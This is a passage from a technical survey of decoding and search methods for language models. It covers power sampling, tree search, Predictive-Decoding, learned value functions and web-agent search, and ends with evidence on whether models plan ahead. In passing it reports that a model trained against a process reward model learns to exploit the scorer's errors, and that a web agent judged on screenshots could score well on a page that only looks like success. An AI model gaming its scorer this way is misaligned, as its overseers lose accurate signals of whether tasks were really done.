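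| Original power sampling | 73.1 | 59.8 | 32.4 | 9.5 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | 78.9 | 55.2 | 32.0 | 11.8 |
| Future-aware correction | 78.2 | 51.2 | 32.5 | 10.6 |
| Cuts at decision points | 79.0 | 59.9 | 34.1 | 13.1 |

In mathematics, the better samplers raise the gain over token-level temperature from about 5 points to nearly 11, so sharpening whole sequences helps more there than the first experiments suggested. It adds almost nothing on the science questions, and two of the whole-sequence methods do worse than token-level temperature at programming. A wrong early choice may do more damage in a long calculation than in a multiple-choice question, which would explain the difference between mathematics and science, but these experiments didn't test that.

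### Results that did not carry over

The original programming result for Phi-3.5-mini is the clearest failure to replicate. Three groups measured the same model on the same 164 tasks.

| Measured by | Plain sampling | Token-level temperature | Power sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karan and Du | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 |
| Zhou and colleagues | 40.5 | 62.2 | 64.9 |
| Azizi and colleagues | 51.8 | 65.9 | 62.8 |

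Power sampling beat token-level temperature by 14.7 points in the original experiment and 2.7 in one rerun, but trailed it by 3.1 in the other. The plain-sampling scores differ by 30 points, so something other than the sampler, such as the prompt or how the programs were extracted and tested, must have a large effect. On GPQA, Zhou and colleagues found that the original algorithm beat token-level temperature for only one of five models.

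Stronger models gain less from sharpening. In *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply*, Theodoropoulos, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-8B, which scores 83.9% on MATH500 with standard decoding. Token-level temperature gave 84.6% and power sampling 82.2%. The model's score on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, did improve, from 84.9% to 90.7%. On the newer Qwen3.5-9B, power sampling was worse than standard decoding on most of their benchmarks.

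One likely reason is that developers have already sharpened such models through training. Zhou and colleagues used the base version of Qwen3-8B, and power sampling raised its accuracy on MATH500 from 58.5% to 79.5%. Ji and colleagues found the same pattern with a DeepSeek mathematics model trained with reinforcement learning, which scored 49.2% with plain sampling, 41.2% with token-level temperature and 49.4% with power sampling.

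Azizi and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that strong sharpening from the first token tends to make a model trained to reason at length finish too early. On Qwen3-4B, token-level temperature lowered HumanEval accuracy from 46.8% to 40.8%, while their own method, which raises α gradually over the first 100 tokens, reached 50.6%. They also reported a 4.2-point gain on MATH500, but Theodoropoulos and colleagues measured no benefit from the method there with the same model (83.2% against 83.3% for standard decoding).

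Theodoropoulos and colleagues point out that the original program also favours short texts, because it rewrites only up to the current length and a text that becomes shorter can never grow again in later rewrites. In a two-token example, the sampler puts half its probability on an unfinished one-token text that the true distribution excludes. They fixed this flaw and ran several chains at different exponents that occasionally exchange texts, so that the less sharpened chains can explore. This raised Qwen3-8B to 88.0% on MATH500. A single chain that generated as many tokens reached 85.6%, so some of the original shortfall came from poor sampling and not from the power distribution itself.

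### Outputs of reinforcement-trained models

Karan and Du also computed the average log-probability per token that the base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gives to MATH500 answers from plain sampling, power sampling and a reinforcement-trained model. Power sampling produced more probable answers than plain sampling, with a noticeable spread. The reinforcement-trained model's answers were heavily concentrated at the most probable end.

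That training rewarded correct answers regardless of their probability, yet it moved the model towards text to which the base model already assigned high probability. This supports the view that reinforcement learning largely sharpens the base model's distribution.

Azizi and colleagues counted a MATH500 problem as solved if any of k answers was correct. The reinforcement-trained model levelled off near 90% after seven or eight attempts, while power sampling reached about 98% after 16. Karan and Du found that plain sampling from the base model catches up with power sampling when k is large. The base model could therefore produce correct solutions to nearly all these problems, and reinforcement training mainly made those solutions more likely on the first attempt.

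Reinforcement learning also made the answers less varied. When each method answered the same problem eight times, Ji and colleagues found that 83% of the answers were duplicates for the reinforcement-trained model, compared with 63% for their sampler and 58% for token-level temperature. These results come from one training recipe on small models, so they don't show that larger training runs on harder tasks only sharpen the model's distribution.

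### When probable answers are correct

Tomihari and Sato's covariance result, which gives the rate at which accuracy changes as α rises, means that sharpening helps only if the model's more probable answers tend to be correct. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, split the covariance into two factors for answers that are either right or wrong:

rate of change of accuracy = A × (1 − A) × (average log-probability of right answers − average log-probability of wrong answers)

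A is the current accuracy, and both averages are taken under the current power distribution. The first part is largest when the model is right half the time and near zero when it is almost always right or wrong. The difference in log-probability determines whether sharpening helps or harms.

A toy example from Ji and colleagues shows both cases. A model has to answer 2 + 2, and starts by planning with probability 0.40 or guessing with probability 0.60. Planning leads to the answer 4 with probability 0.95, and guessing with probability 0.55. The four possible texts therefore have probabilities of 0.38 (plan, 4), 0.02 (plan, 5), 0.33 (guess, 4) and 0.27 (guess, 5).

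Plain sampling is right 71% of the time. At α = 4, token-level temperature is right 74% of the time, because it guesses in 84% of cases. The power distribution is right 86% of the time. If the model had the same probabilities but the question were 2 + 3, the decoder would do the same thing, but plain sampling would be right 29% of the time and the power distribution only 14%.

The difference in log-probability can also change sign as α grows. Xiao and colleagues prove that in the limit, it becomes the difference in log-probability between the most probable right answer and the most probable wrong one. Sharpening can therefore help at first and do harm as α increases further, which reconciles these gains with the translation results.

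Suppose a translation model gives a total probability of 0.699 to 2,000 equally likely good translations, 0.300 to 30,000 equally likely garbled ones, and 0.001 to a blank. Under the power distribution, the shares are:

| α | Good | Garbled | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.9% | 30.0% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 98.4% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 96.8% | 0.0% | 3.2% |
| 8 | 30.8% | 0.0% | 69.2% |
| 16 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

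Each good translation is more probable than a garbled one, so moderate sharpening removes the garbled ones. Strong sharpening removes the good ones too, because the blank translation is more probable than any single one of them. Exact search in translation corresponds to the limit of large α, while Karan and Du stopped at α = 4.

Keeping the exponent moderate may not prevent blank replies when answers are long, because their probability is spread over far more texts. Suppose that at each of 600 positions, the most probable token has probability 0.95 and many others share the rest. Raising each answer's probability to the power α = 4 and adding the results gives about 10⁻⁵⁴. If the model gives a blank reply a probability of one in a million, its fourth power is 10⁻²⁴, so an exact power sampler would nearly always return the blank.

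Power sampling avoids this because it can only accept texts that token-level temperature proposes. At α = 4, token-level temperature would propose an opening that improbable about once in 10²⁴ attempts. The answers Karan and Du obtained were slightly longer than those from plain sampling. As with narrow beams in translation, the good results probably depend on the search never reaching some very probable but useless texts.

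The best exponent also differs from problem to problem. Xiao and colleagues ran power sampling on 20 problems from MATH500 with exponents from 1 to 16. One problem reached its highest accuracy only at 16, while another was already answered correctly every time at 2. Using one exponent for all problems lowered accuracy by at least 13 percentage points on average compared with using the best exponent for each. That figure is probably too high, because they picked the best exponents using the same 16 answers per setting that they scored.

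Their method adjusts α for each problem without knowing the right answer. It draws several answers, checks whether those that agree with one another also have higher sequence probabilities, and raises α if they do and lowers it if they don't. It then returns the most common answer. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B it scored 81.4% on MATH500, compared with 74.8% for power sampling at α = 4, but the two scores aren't directly comparable because the final vote alone can add several points. The method also uses agreement as a substitute for correctness, so if most answers share a mistake and have higher sequence probabilities, it raises α and makes the mistake more common.

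## Tree search experiments and what the tree is scored on

Power sampling and its variants all favour texts with a high probability under the model, but tree search can also maximize other scores. *Language Models can Self-Improve at State-Value Estimation for Better Search* (2025) notes that adapting a classical search method to a language model requires choosing only how to generate new states and how to evaluate them. The language model nearly always generates the states, so the systems differ mainly in how they evaluate them.

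### Monte Carlo tree search over text

Monte Carlo tree search estimates the value of a position by trying out continuations and recording how they turn out. Researchers developed it for games, and it supplied the lookahead in AlphaGo, the program that reached superhuman strength at Go. In text generation, a position is a prefix, and a move appends the next piece of text.

The designer of a tree search has to decide how much text each move adds. According to *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), single-token moves limit the options at each point but make the tree very deep. Moves of a whole reasoning step make the tree shallower, but there are so many possible steps that the search can only sample a few. *DeepSearch* (2025) adds 256 tokens per move in texts of up to 16,384 tokens, so its tree is at most about 64 moves deep. In tests with moves of 128 to 1,024 tokens, longer moves made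 the search less likely to find a correct solution.

Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, divide each round of the search into four phases:

1. Select. Move down the tree from the prompt to a prefix that the search has not yet extended.
2. Expand. Sample several next pieces from the language model and add them to the tree.
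3. Evaluate. Finish the text from a new piece with a rollout, sampled from the model this time instead of greedy, and score the result.
4. Back up. Pass the score to every prefix on the path, updating its visit count and its average score.

A common rule for choosing branches in the first phase adds a bonus for few visits to each branch's average score:

average score + c × √(log(visits to the prefix) / visits to the branch)

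The constant c sets how much the search explores. In the running example, suppose a checker gives 1 to "The fox", 0.5 to "Thanks" and 0 to the other two replies. The model continues "The" with "fox" 30% of the time, so after ten rollouts from each opening, "The" averages about 0.3 and "Thanks" averages 0.5. A decoder that stopped here would choose "Thanks". If the search continues, the bonus still sends some rounds to "The", where the tree adds separate branches for "cat", "dog" and "fox". Later rounds through "The" then mostly choose "fox". If the next twenty all chose it, the average for "The" would rise to 23/30, or 0.77, and the decoder would write "The fox", the least probable reply.

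With a small search budget, a prefix's value is the average score of the continuations the model would write without search. With a larger budget, it approaches the value of the best continuation the model can produce. Some versions back up the highest score instead of the average. They find a good continuation sooner, but they never average out a score that was too high by mistake. The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recommends the highest score where a test gives a reliable pass or fail, as in programming, and the average where scores vary a lot.

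### Predictive-Decoding and the model's own likelihood

A simpler method keeps the rollouts and drops the tree. Model predictive control is an engineering technique in which a controller plans several moves ahead, carries out only the first, and plans again from wherever that leads. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Myopic Generation of Language Models for Reasoning and Planning*, apply it to text under the name Predictive-Decoding:

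1. Sample K continuations of the current prefix, each a few reasoning steps long.
2. Give each continuation the weight exp(p / τ), where p is its probability under the model and τ is a constant.
3. Draw one continuation at random in proportion to the weights and append only its first step.
4. Repeat from the longer prefix, reusing earlier continuations that still fit.

In the running example with τ = 0.1, "Thanks" has weight e⁴, or about 55, and "The cat" has weight e²·², or about 9. With many samples, the decoder opens with "Thanks" 83% of the time, compared with 40% for plain sampling. As τ shrinks and K grows, the decoder always takes the first step of the most probable continuation. This is a sampled version of K-step lookahead, with reasoning steps in place of tokens.

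Ma and colleagues first measured how often greedy decoding misses a more probable answer. They defined the myopic gap as the probability of the most probable answer found by beam search or their own method, minus the probability of the greedy answer. They tested Meta's 2024 model Llama-3 8B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, and on the harder MATH problems. The gap exceeded 0.01 on 62.8% of GSM8K problems and 59.1% of MATH problems. On GSM8K, it exceeded 0.01 for 76.5% of the wrong answers and 57.3% of the right ones.

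Despite its name, the myopic gap measures the decoder's search errors, not whether the network computes anything about later tokens. It is also an absolute difference, so a problem whose answers all have probabilities below 0.01 counts as non-myopic even when greedy decoding misses an answer a hundred times more probable than the one it returns.

In the main experiments, Llama-3 8B wrote a short program for each problem, and running the program gave the answer. The computation column shows computation relative to one greedy answer, and the other columns show the percentage of correct answers.

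| Method | Computation | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1 | 71.3 | 29.7 |
| Beam search | 64 | 78.4 | 34.4 |
| Predictive-Decoding | 22 | 78.5 | 34.0 |
| Majority vote, 8 ordinary answers | 8 | 80.9 | 31.8 |
| Majority vote, 8 Predictive-Decoding answers | 172 | 81.3 | 40.3 |

Predictive-Decoding matched beam search with a third of the computation. Voting among eight ordinary answers, without lookahead, used even less computation and did better on GSM8K, but not on MATH. The larger Llama-3 70B gained less on GSM8K, rising from 90.1% to 93.1%.

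Varying the length of the continuations separates the effect of the horizon from that of favouring probable steps. On GSM8K, looking one step ahead already gave 77.0%, and looking six steps ahead gave 78.5%. On the HumanEval programming tasks, ordinary decoding scored 44.3%, one step of lookahead 45.1% and six steps 57.3%, so nearly all of the gain came from looking further ahead. But lookahead lowered DeepSeek Coder's score on MBPP, another set of programming tasks, from 38.6% to 34.0%.

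The combined system favours a step according to the model's probability for about the next six steps. It gives no weight to later steps, although this window moves forward with each step.

### The model's judgement of its own work

A model can also score a text by answering a question about it. In Tree of Thoughts, a 2023 method, the model proposes several candidates for the next step of a solution, then rates each partial solution in response to a second prompt. Wei and colleagues describe two common choices for the ordinary search procedure that uses these ratings, beam search and a depth-first search that abandons low-rated paths. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) also lists variants that use Monte Carlo tree search.

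Such a system maximizes the model's rating, which is supposed to reflect whether a partial solution will lead to a correct answer. The intended horizon is therefore the whole problem, even if the search looks only one step ahead. The actual horizon depends on how well the ratings predict success, and they can predict it poorly for unfinished work. Ma and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate partial attempts at household tasks in AlfWorld, a text-based simulation, and compared its ratings with human annotators' ratings. The correlation was 0.13, rising to 0.29 when GPT-3.5 also saw the next three steps.

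Ma and colleagues also tested a beam search over reasoning steps that uses the model's own ratings. In earlier work with Codex, a 175-billion-parameter OpenAI model, this method had raised GSM8K accuracy from 72.0% to 80.2%. With Llama-3 8B, it lowered accuracy from 71.3% to 63.9% and used 16 times the computation of greedy decoding. They attribute the drop to overconfident scores.

### How accurate the scorer has to be

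*When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (Chen, White and colleagues, 2024) measured how accurate the scoring must be for tree search to be useful. CodeLlama-13B, a 2023 code model, wrote SQL database queries, and small Python programs to solve GSM8K problems. The paper compared tree search with re-ranking, which samples several complete programs and returns the one with the highest score.

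The tree search extends a program by one line or clause at a time, has the model complete it, and scores the completed versions, because models did badly at scoring unfinished programs in early tests. The score is the probability that a model answers "Yes" when asked whether the program is correct.

The first experiments controlled accuracy by using a simulated scorer that had access to the right answer but inverted its score at random in a fixed share of cases. When the scorer was at most 80% accurate, tree search did worse than re-ranking. At 90%, tree search improved sharply and began to do better than re-ranking. It also took at least 10 to 20 times as long as re-ranking.

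They then used real models as scorers. The table shows results on 400 questions from Spider, a collection of SQL tasks. Greedy decoding answered 62.3% correctly. Scorer accuracy is how often the scorer ranks a correct program above a wrong one.

| Scorer | Scorer accuracy | Re-ranking | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B | 58.2% | 57.5% | 55.5% |
| CodeLlama-13B, shown the result of running the program | 83.6% | 65.5% | 62.5% |
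| The same, with extra training as a scorer | 88.5% | 70.3% | 67.5% |
| Simulated perfect scorer | 100% | 71.0% | 76.2% |

When CodeLlama scored its own programs without running them, tree search and re-ranking both did worse than greedy decoding. Tree search beat re-ranking only with a perfect scorer, and even then it had no statistically significant advantage on a second set of SQL tasks or on GSM8K.

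Examining more candidates also gives the scorer more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a scorer gives a high score to one wrong program in ten. Among five wrong programs, the chance that at least one gets a high score is 41%, and among fifty it is over 99%. Tree search also commits to partial programs as it goes. Chen and colleagues examined 28 Spider questions that re-ranking answered correctly and tree search did not. In 17, the scorer had ranked a wrong program above a right one, and in the other 11, the search stopped before finding a right one.

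These models are old, and newer scorers are more accurate. Even in 2024, GPT-4-Turbo ranked GSM8K programs correctly 93.8% of the time, above the threshold, although its cost kept it out of the tree search experiments. The threshold probably varies with the task and the number of candidates. Wei and colleagues report more broadly that extra rollouts can lower accuracy when a scorer is only weakly related to correctness, and that a large search budget brings little benefit on short or easy problems.

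### Learned value functions

A developer can instead train a separate model to estimate how likely a partial solution is to end in a correct answer. For mathematics, this is usually a process reward model, which scores each reasoning step. If its estimates were exact, the decoder could choose the best-scoring step each time without looking further ahead, as it can with an exact value function.

Cinquin and colleagues tested this on 23 sets of mathematics problems with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and the process reward model its developers trained for it. The baseline, best-of-8, writes eight complete solutions and returns the one whose final step scores highest.

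| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | 72.7% |
| Beam search, width 4 | 71.9% |
| Majority vote, 8 solutions | 71.4% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% |
| Best of 20 candidate steps, one step at a time | 71.2% |
| Always extending the highest-scoring prefix | 46.0% |

Beam search and Monte Carlo tree search did not differ significantly from best-of-8, but they generated many more tokens. At least one of the eight solutions was correct 79.8% of the time, so the scorer often failed to pick a correct solution when there was one.

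Its step scores also became less reliable further from the end of a solution. Their correlation with the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end and 0.37 ten steps earlier. This explains the order of the methods. Monte Carlo tree search did about as well as best-of-8 because it used only the scores of finished solutions. The method that always extended the highest-scoring prefix depended on the unreliable early scores. Cinquin and colleagues also wrote an algorithm that kept sampling candidate steps until a better score was unlikely to justify more sampling. It reached at most 71.4%, significantly below best-of-8, so maximizing the learned score more thoroughly did not improve accuracy.

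Other experiments are more favourable to search. *CMCTS* (2025) reports that Monte Carlo tree search with a process reward model, restricted to human-like sequences of reasoning steps, let a 7-billion-parameter model outperform a 72-billion-parameter one on several mathematics benchmarks. Ma and colleagues replaced the likelihood in Predictive-Decoding with a learned scorer called Math-Shepherd, and used the same scorer in several other methods. On GSM8K with Llama-3 8B, ranking complete answers gave 85.9% with eight times the computation of a single answer. With 64 times the computation, Monte Carlo tree search gave 85.5% and Predictive-Decoding gave 89.9%.

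Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. Wei and colleagues report that Monte Carlo tree search gains 10% to 40% over greedy decoding in mathematics and programming, where a program can often check the result. The advantage is much smaller, and sometimes disappears, when the baseline also generates several answers and picks one with the same scorer.

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried to use tree search during training and gave up. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its report on a model trained to reason at length, lists this among its unsuccessful attempts. The developers prompted the model to mark its reasoning steps with tags, searched for answers with Monte Carlo tree search and a pre-trained value model, and trained both models on the results. They planned to repeat this until both were strong, as DeepMind had done with AlphaGo, but ran into two problems:

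- Text has far more possible continuations than a board game. The developers limited how many the search could add at each point, but the search could then get stuck on mediocre solutions.
- The value model steers every step, so its errors affect all the text the search produces. The developers found it hard to train one that was accurate for individual steps, and without it the cycle did not improve either model.

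They also rejected process reward models for large-scale training, partly because the main model learns to exploit the scorer's errors. The final system rewards correct answers instead, and the trained model checks its work and backtracks within a single long text. They add that tree search with a pre-trained value model can still help after training, and that their failure with tree search doesn't prove the approach can't work. *DeepSearch* later used Monte Carlo tree search in training again.

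Search with a learned value function maximizes an estimate of the whole solution's success. The model's likelihood affects the result only through the candidates the model generates.

### Searching through real web pages

A language model can also control software, for example by clicking and typing on websites. Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024), in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, built a tree whose nodes are pages that the system actually reached:

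1. Sample 20 proposals for the next action from the model and keep the five most frequent.
2. Carry out each action in the browser and record the page it leads to.
3. Choose the most promising page not yet examined and score it. GPT-4o sees the task and screenshots of the pages so far, and answers whether the task is done (1), under way (0.5) or failing (0). The score is the average of 20 such answers.
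4. Return to that page, by resetting the website and repeating the actions that led there, and continue from it.
5. After 20 pages, or once a score is high enough, go to the best page found.

The search looked at most five actions ahead. On the 910 tasks of VisualWebArena, which include shopping and classified-advertisement sites, it raised the success rate of a GPT-4o agent from 18.9% to 26.4%. On WebArena, a related set of 812 tasks, the rate rose from 15.0% to 19.2%. These scores are low by current standards, but the comparison between scorers is still informative. Koh and colleagues made it on 200 VisualWebArena tasks:

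| Scorer | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (no search) | 24.5% |
| GPT-4o, one answer per page | 28.5% |
| LLaVA, a smaller model, 20 answers | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o, 20 answers | 37.0% |
| The benchmark's own test of success | 43.5% |

Tree search clearly beat re-ranking here, unlike in the mathematics and SQL experiments. Re-ranking, which completes several whole attempts and chooses the best, levelled off at about 30%, while searching only five pages gave 32.0% with roughly the same computation as five whole attempts. This may be because each real page corrects the model's expectations before it continues, while a rollout in text can build on an early mistake. The tasks and models also differ between the studies, so this explanation is untested.

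Going back is harder in an environment than in text, where the decoder only has to delete some tokens. If a search tries out an action by placing an order, the order remains even if the search later prefers another branch. Koh and colleagues suggest blocking such actions. *WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) postpones them. It flags risky buttons in advance, then checks the browser's network traffic after each click for requests that usually change data on the server. If it finds one, it rules out returning to any earlier page and starts a new tree from the current page. To go back after harmless actions, it replays them in a separate browser tab and stops if the pages no longer match.

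This system completed 54.6% of WebArena tasks with GPT-4o. Search is only part of the reason for this score, because Dihan and colleagues also improved how the agent proposes actions. Another agent had already reached 45.7% without search.

### Text scores and outcome scores

Predictive-Decoding also helps on tasks in an environment. On the simulated household tasks in AlfWorld, it raised the success rate of Llama-3.1 70B from 19.4% to 44.0%. While looking ahead, the model predicts both its own later actions and the simulator's responses. The score is the probability of that predicted text and doesn't include whether the task succeeds. Success improved because more probable sequences of actions succeeded more often.

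Extending that horizon from six steps to sixty would make the system choose actions that begin a longer stretch of probable text. The state of the household would still affect the choice only through the text the model predicts about it. If the scorer instead evaluates the state after real actions, the system chooses actions that lead to high-scoring states. For example, suppose a user asks an agent to cancel an order, and the cancel button is broken. A likelihood scorer favours clicking the button, because that usually comes next in such text and the predicted reply is a confirmation. A search that clicks the button and scores the resulting page can then choose an unusual route, such as a form in the help pages, if that route ends with a cancelled order.

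The horizon of such a system also includes events that the model does not write, such as a server's response. The system still searches only as many actions ahead as the tree is deep, and relies on the scorer's estimates beyond that.

A system that scores states of an environment may still not maximize the intended outcome. *VisualWebArena* (2024) gives a reward of 1 only if the changes to the website's state achieve the task's goal, but an agent usually has no access to that test. *ExACT* (2024) notes that the true state, such as the contents of a database, is often hidden, so value functions score the pages the agent has seen. Most of Koh and colleagues' experiments therefore maximized GPT-4o's judgement of screenshots, and a page that only looked like success would have scored just as well. Only the search that used the benchmark's own test maximized the actual result.

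## Evidence on whether the model itself looks ahead

In the systems described so far, the lookahead comes from the decoder, a separate scorer or further training. The network that computes next-token probabilities might also look ahead before any decoder acts. It could work out what is likely to come later because this helps it predict the next token. It could also shift probability towards tokens that make later text easier to predict, making its current prediction somewhat worse. Experiments have found much evidence that trained networks anticipate later text, but very little of it bears on whether they shift probability in this way.

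### Why pre-training gives no reason to ease later predictions

Pre-training, the initial training on existing text that produces a base model, does not reward a model for favouring an opening that is easy to continue, as the loss calculations for "The" and "Thanks" showed. The prefixes come from the training text whatever the model predicts, so skewing the prediction towards such an opening only raises the loss at the opening.

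This increase in loss can be very small. In the running example, 60% of replies open with "The" and 40% with "Thanks". A model that gives them probabilities of 0.59 and 0.41 raises its average loss at the first token by only 0.0002. The argument therefore holds only if no gain at all offsets that increase.

Ordinary pre-training does not push the model towards openings that make the second word easier to predict, because it supplies the opening. It would do so if the model had to predict the second word after an opening it had drawn itself. The average loss at the second word is 1.095 after "The" and zero after "Thanks". Moving one percentage point of probability from "The" to "Thanks" would therefore lower the expected loss at the second word by about 0.011, roughly fifty times the increase in loss at the first word, so training would favour "Thanks". Decoders that sharpen the distribution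 over whole sequences make a similar trade-off after training.

The argument is about what the loss rewards, but a real network never minimizes its loss perfectly. A small or undertrained model makes errors, and some of them will happen to favour predictable continuations, though nothing in the loss pushes them in that direction. The argument stops applying once the training text includes the model's own output or developers reward complete responses.

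### Computation that serves later positions

Pre-training rewards a network for preparing information it will need later, because the loss at later positions also adjusts the computation at earlier ones. At each position, a transformer computes a series of internal vectors called hidden states, and attention makes these vectors available to later positions.

Induction heads are a well-known example. An attention head is a component that copies information from one position to another. Suppose a text mentions Ada Quill. At "Quill", one head records that the previous token was "Ada". When "Ada" appears again, a second head, the induction head, finds the position with that record and raises the probability that "Quill" comes next. The record does little to predict the word after the first "Quill". The network learns to make the record because doing so lowers the loss at a later position.

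A network has limited computation per token, so computing information for later tokens can make the current prediction slightly worse. The network therefore does not use its computation only for the current token, but the loss still pushes each next-token probability towards the most accurate estimate that the computation allows.

### Myopic perception and myopic action

In a forum discussion, alignment researchers distinguished myopic perception from myopic action. A model with myopic perception computes nothing about tokens beyond the next one. A model with myopic action chooses each output only for how well it predicts the current token, never to make later tokens easier to predict. On this account, base models have myopic action but not myopic perception, and the participants who proposed the terms considered myopic action the important property.

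The choice between "a" and "an" shows how a model can look ahead purely to predict the current token. If a description of a caged animal ends "The animal in the cage is", the correct article depends on a noun that comes later. If "a" is the right article 95% of the time in general, a model that used only this base rate would have a loss of 3.0 whenever the text continued with "an". If it inferred from the description that the animal was probably an orangutan, and gave "an" a probability of 0.9, its loss would be 0.1, so pre-training rewards the inference at the article itself.

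One participant tried this on GPT-3, a large base model that OpenAI released in 2020. After a description of a fierce orange predator from India, GPT-3 gave "a" a higher probability than "an", and when the participant forced "an", it continued with "Indian tiger". After a description of a clever orange ape from Indonesia, the probabilities were split 55 to 45 between "a" and "an", and GPT-3 continued with "orangutan" after either. Many published texts contain "a orangutan", which may explain the nearly even split. The shift between the two cases could also partly come from word associations, since the descriptions differed in wording.

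Even a clean result would be evidence against myopic perception but not against myopic action. GPT-3 gave "an" more probability because "an" was more likely to come next. Non-myopic action would require it to give one article more probability than that article's frequency in such texts justified, because the nouns that follow it are easier to predict.

### Training without the gradient to earlier positions

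*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) tests two explanations for why a network's hidden states contain information that later positions use. Under "pre-caching", the network computes information to help with later predictions, even though it is useless for the current one. Under "breadcrumbs", the network computes only what helps with the current prediction, and the same information turns out to be useful later. For example, recognizing that a text is in French helps predict the next word and every word after it.

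Myopic training blocks the gradient from the loss at one position to the computation at earlier ones, though later positions can still read the earlier hidden states. It therefore doesn't reward the network for pre-caching, which means computing features that only help later predictions. The network can still infer "orangutan" before it predicts "an", because that inference helps it predict "an".

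The first experiment uses an artificial task that is very hard without preparation. The network reads a series of random numbers. At each step it usually has to return the current number, but with probability p it has to return the sum of a sine function applied to each of the previous ten. The easy solution is to compute the sine of each number when it arrives, store the result, and add up the stored results when needed. The table gives the error of small two-layer networks, divided by p. Always answering zero gives 1.26.

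| Training | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.0030 | 0.0074 |
| Myopic | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

Ordinary training nearly solved the task, and myopic training did little better than answering zero. Wu and colleagues fitted linear probes, simple models that predict a chosen quantity from the hidden states. The probes could recover the sine of the current number after the first layer, although no prediction at that step uses it. This held even at p = 0.01, where about 90% of the stored values are never needed.

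The result for language was much weaker. Wu and colleagues trained models with the GPT-2 architecture (124 million parameters) from scratch on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens each.

| Model | Average loss per token |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| Trained only for the current token, reading the ordinary model's earlier hidden states | 3.26 |
| No access to earlier tokens | 5.33 |

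Blocking the gradient raised the loss by 0.12, so the model gave the text's actual tokens about 11% less probability on average. Reading earlier tokens lowers the loss by 2.05, and the myopically trained model kept 94% of that benefit. Most of the useful information in GPT-2's hidden states therefore looks like breadcrumbs, meaning information computed to predict the next token that also helps predict later ones. The myopically trained model was better than the ordinary one at the start of a passage, where it could use all its computation for the next token, but it fell behind as the text grew longer.

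The model in the third row benefits from the ordinary model's preparation for later positions but does none of its own, and it predicts slightly better, by 0.02. This difference comes closest to measuring a sacrifice, because it estimates how much accuracy the ordinary model loses at the current position by using some of its computation to prepare for later ones. The loss is spread over all predictions, and the figure doesn't show whether the ordinary model's errors favour tokens with predictable continuations.

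Larger models pre-cache more. When Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap between the two kinds of training widened with size from 70 million parameters upwards. They continued training existing models because they had too little data to train the larger ones from scratch. The existing models had already learned to pre-cache, so some of the gap may come from disrupting what they had learned. Current models are far larger, and the passages were only 64 tokens long, so we don't know how much current models pre-cache.

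### Reading later tokens out of hidden states

Other researchers have looked for information about later tokens in models trained in the ordinary way. *Future Lens* (Pal et al., 2023) showed that a single hidden state can be used to predict, to some extent, tokens beyond the next one. This was early evidence against the view that models look only one token ahead.

A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not be using it. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) point out that a probe could predict many future tokens of a model that only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, which requires no planning. They also checked a 2025 result by Dong and colleagues, who asked models to continue a story by introducing an animal and found that a probe on the prompt's hidden states could predict which animal would appear.

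Hanna and Ameisen reproduced the probing result for Llama-3 8B and then tested whether the model used the information. They replaced all the hidden states at the last token of one prompt with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. If those states stored the choice of animal, the new animal should have appeared. It appeared in fewer than 10% of cases for every model they tested, and in most cases the animal didn't change. The text before the animal was also generic. Many other animals would fit in "a small, curious fox", for example.

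In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained linear probes to predict upcoming tokens in ordinary text, using three models' continuations of 1,000 text samples. The probes' accuracy fell steadily with distance, and eight tokens ahead they did no better than a guess based on word frequencies. This is weak evidence that the models contain no information about tokens that far ahead, because linear probes trained on so little data could miss information stored in a more complicated form.

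### The article example inside a network

Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for calling something planning. An internal representation of a later word must cause the model to write that word, which they call forward planning. The representation must also cause the model to write earlier words that fit the later one, which they call backward planning. After "The capital of Texas", a network may already represent "Austin" and later write it because of that. This is only forward planning, because the next word would be "is" whatever the capital was.

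Their main test uses 458 descriptions of professions and objects, of which 105 call for "an". One begins "Someone who handles financial records is", and the expected continuation is "an accountant". They ran the test on Alibaba's open Qwen-3 models. The two smallest, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always predicted "a". The model with 14 billion parameters predicted "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, and the models in between did moderately well.

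Some failures occurred because the model did not use information it could compute. In a second test, the models completed sentences such as one about five dogs, four of which had left. Small models got the number right but wrote "there are 1 dog". Hanna and Ameisen suggest that teacher forcing may partly explain this. If a model fails to predict "an" during training, the training text supplies "an" anyway, so the noun is no harder to predict afterwards. Models trained by reinforcement learning on their own output must continue from the wrong article, so they may face more pressure to plan.

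To look inside the networks, they used transcoders, which are auxiliary models that break down a layer's activity into thousands of features, each ideally standing for one concept. Before Qwen-3 14B wrote the article, features for "accountant" were already active and were raising the probability of "an". Three interventions tested whether these features mattered:

- Setting them to zero made the correct article less likely in cases that needed "an", and had almost no effect in cases that needed "a".
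- Where a model had failed, multiplying their activity by five made "an" much more likely. Multiplying randomly chosen features didn't help.
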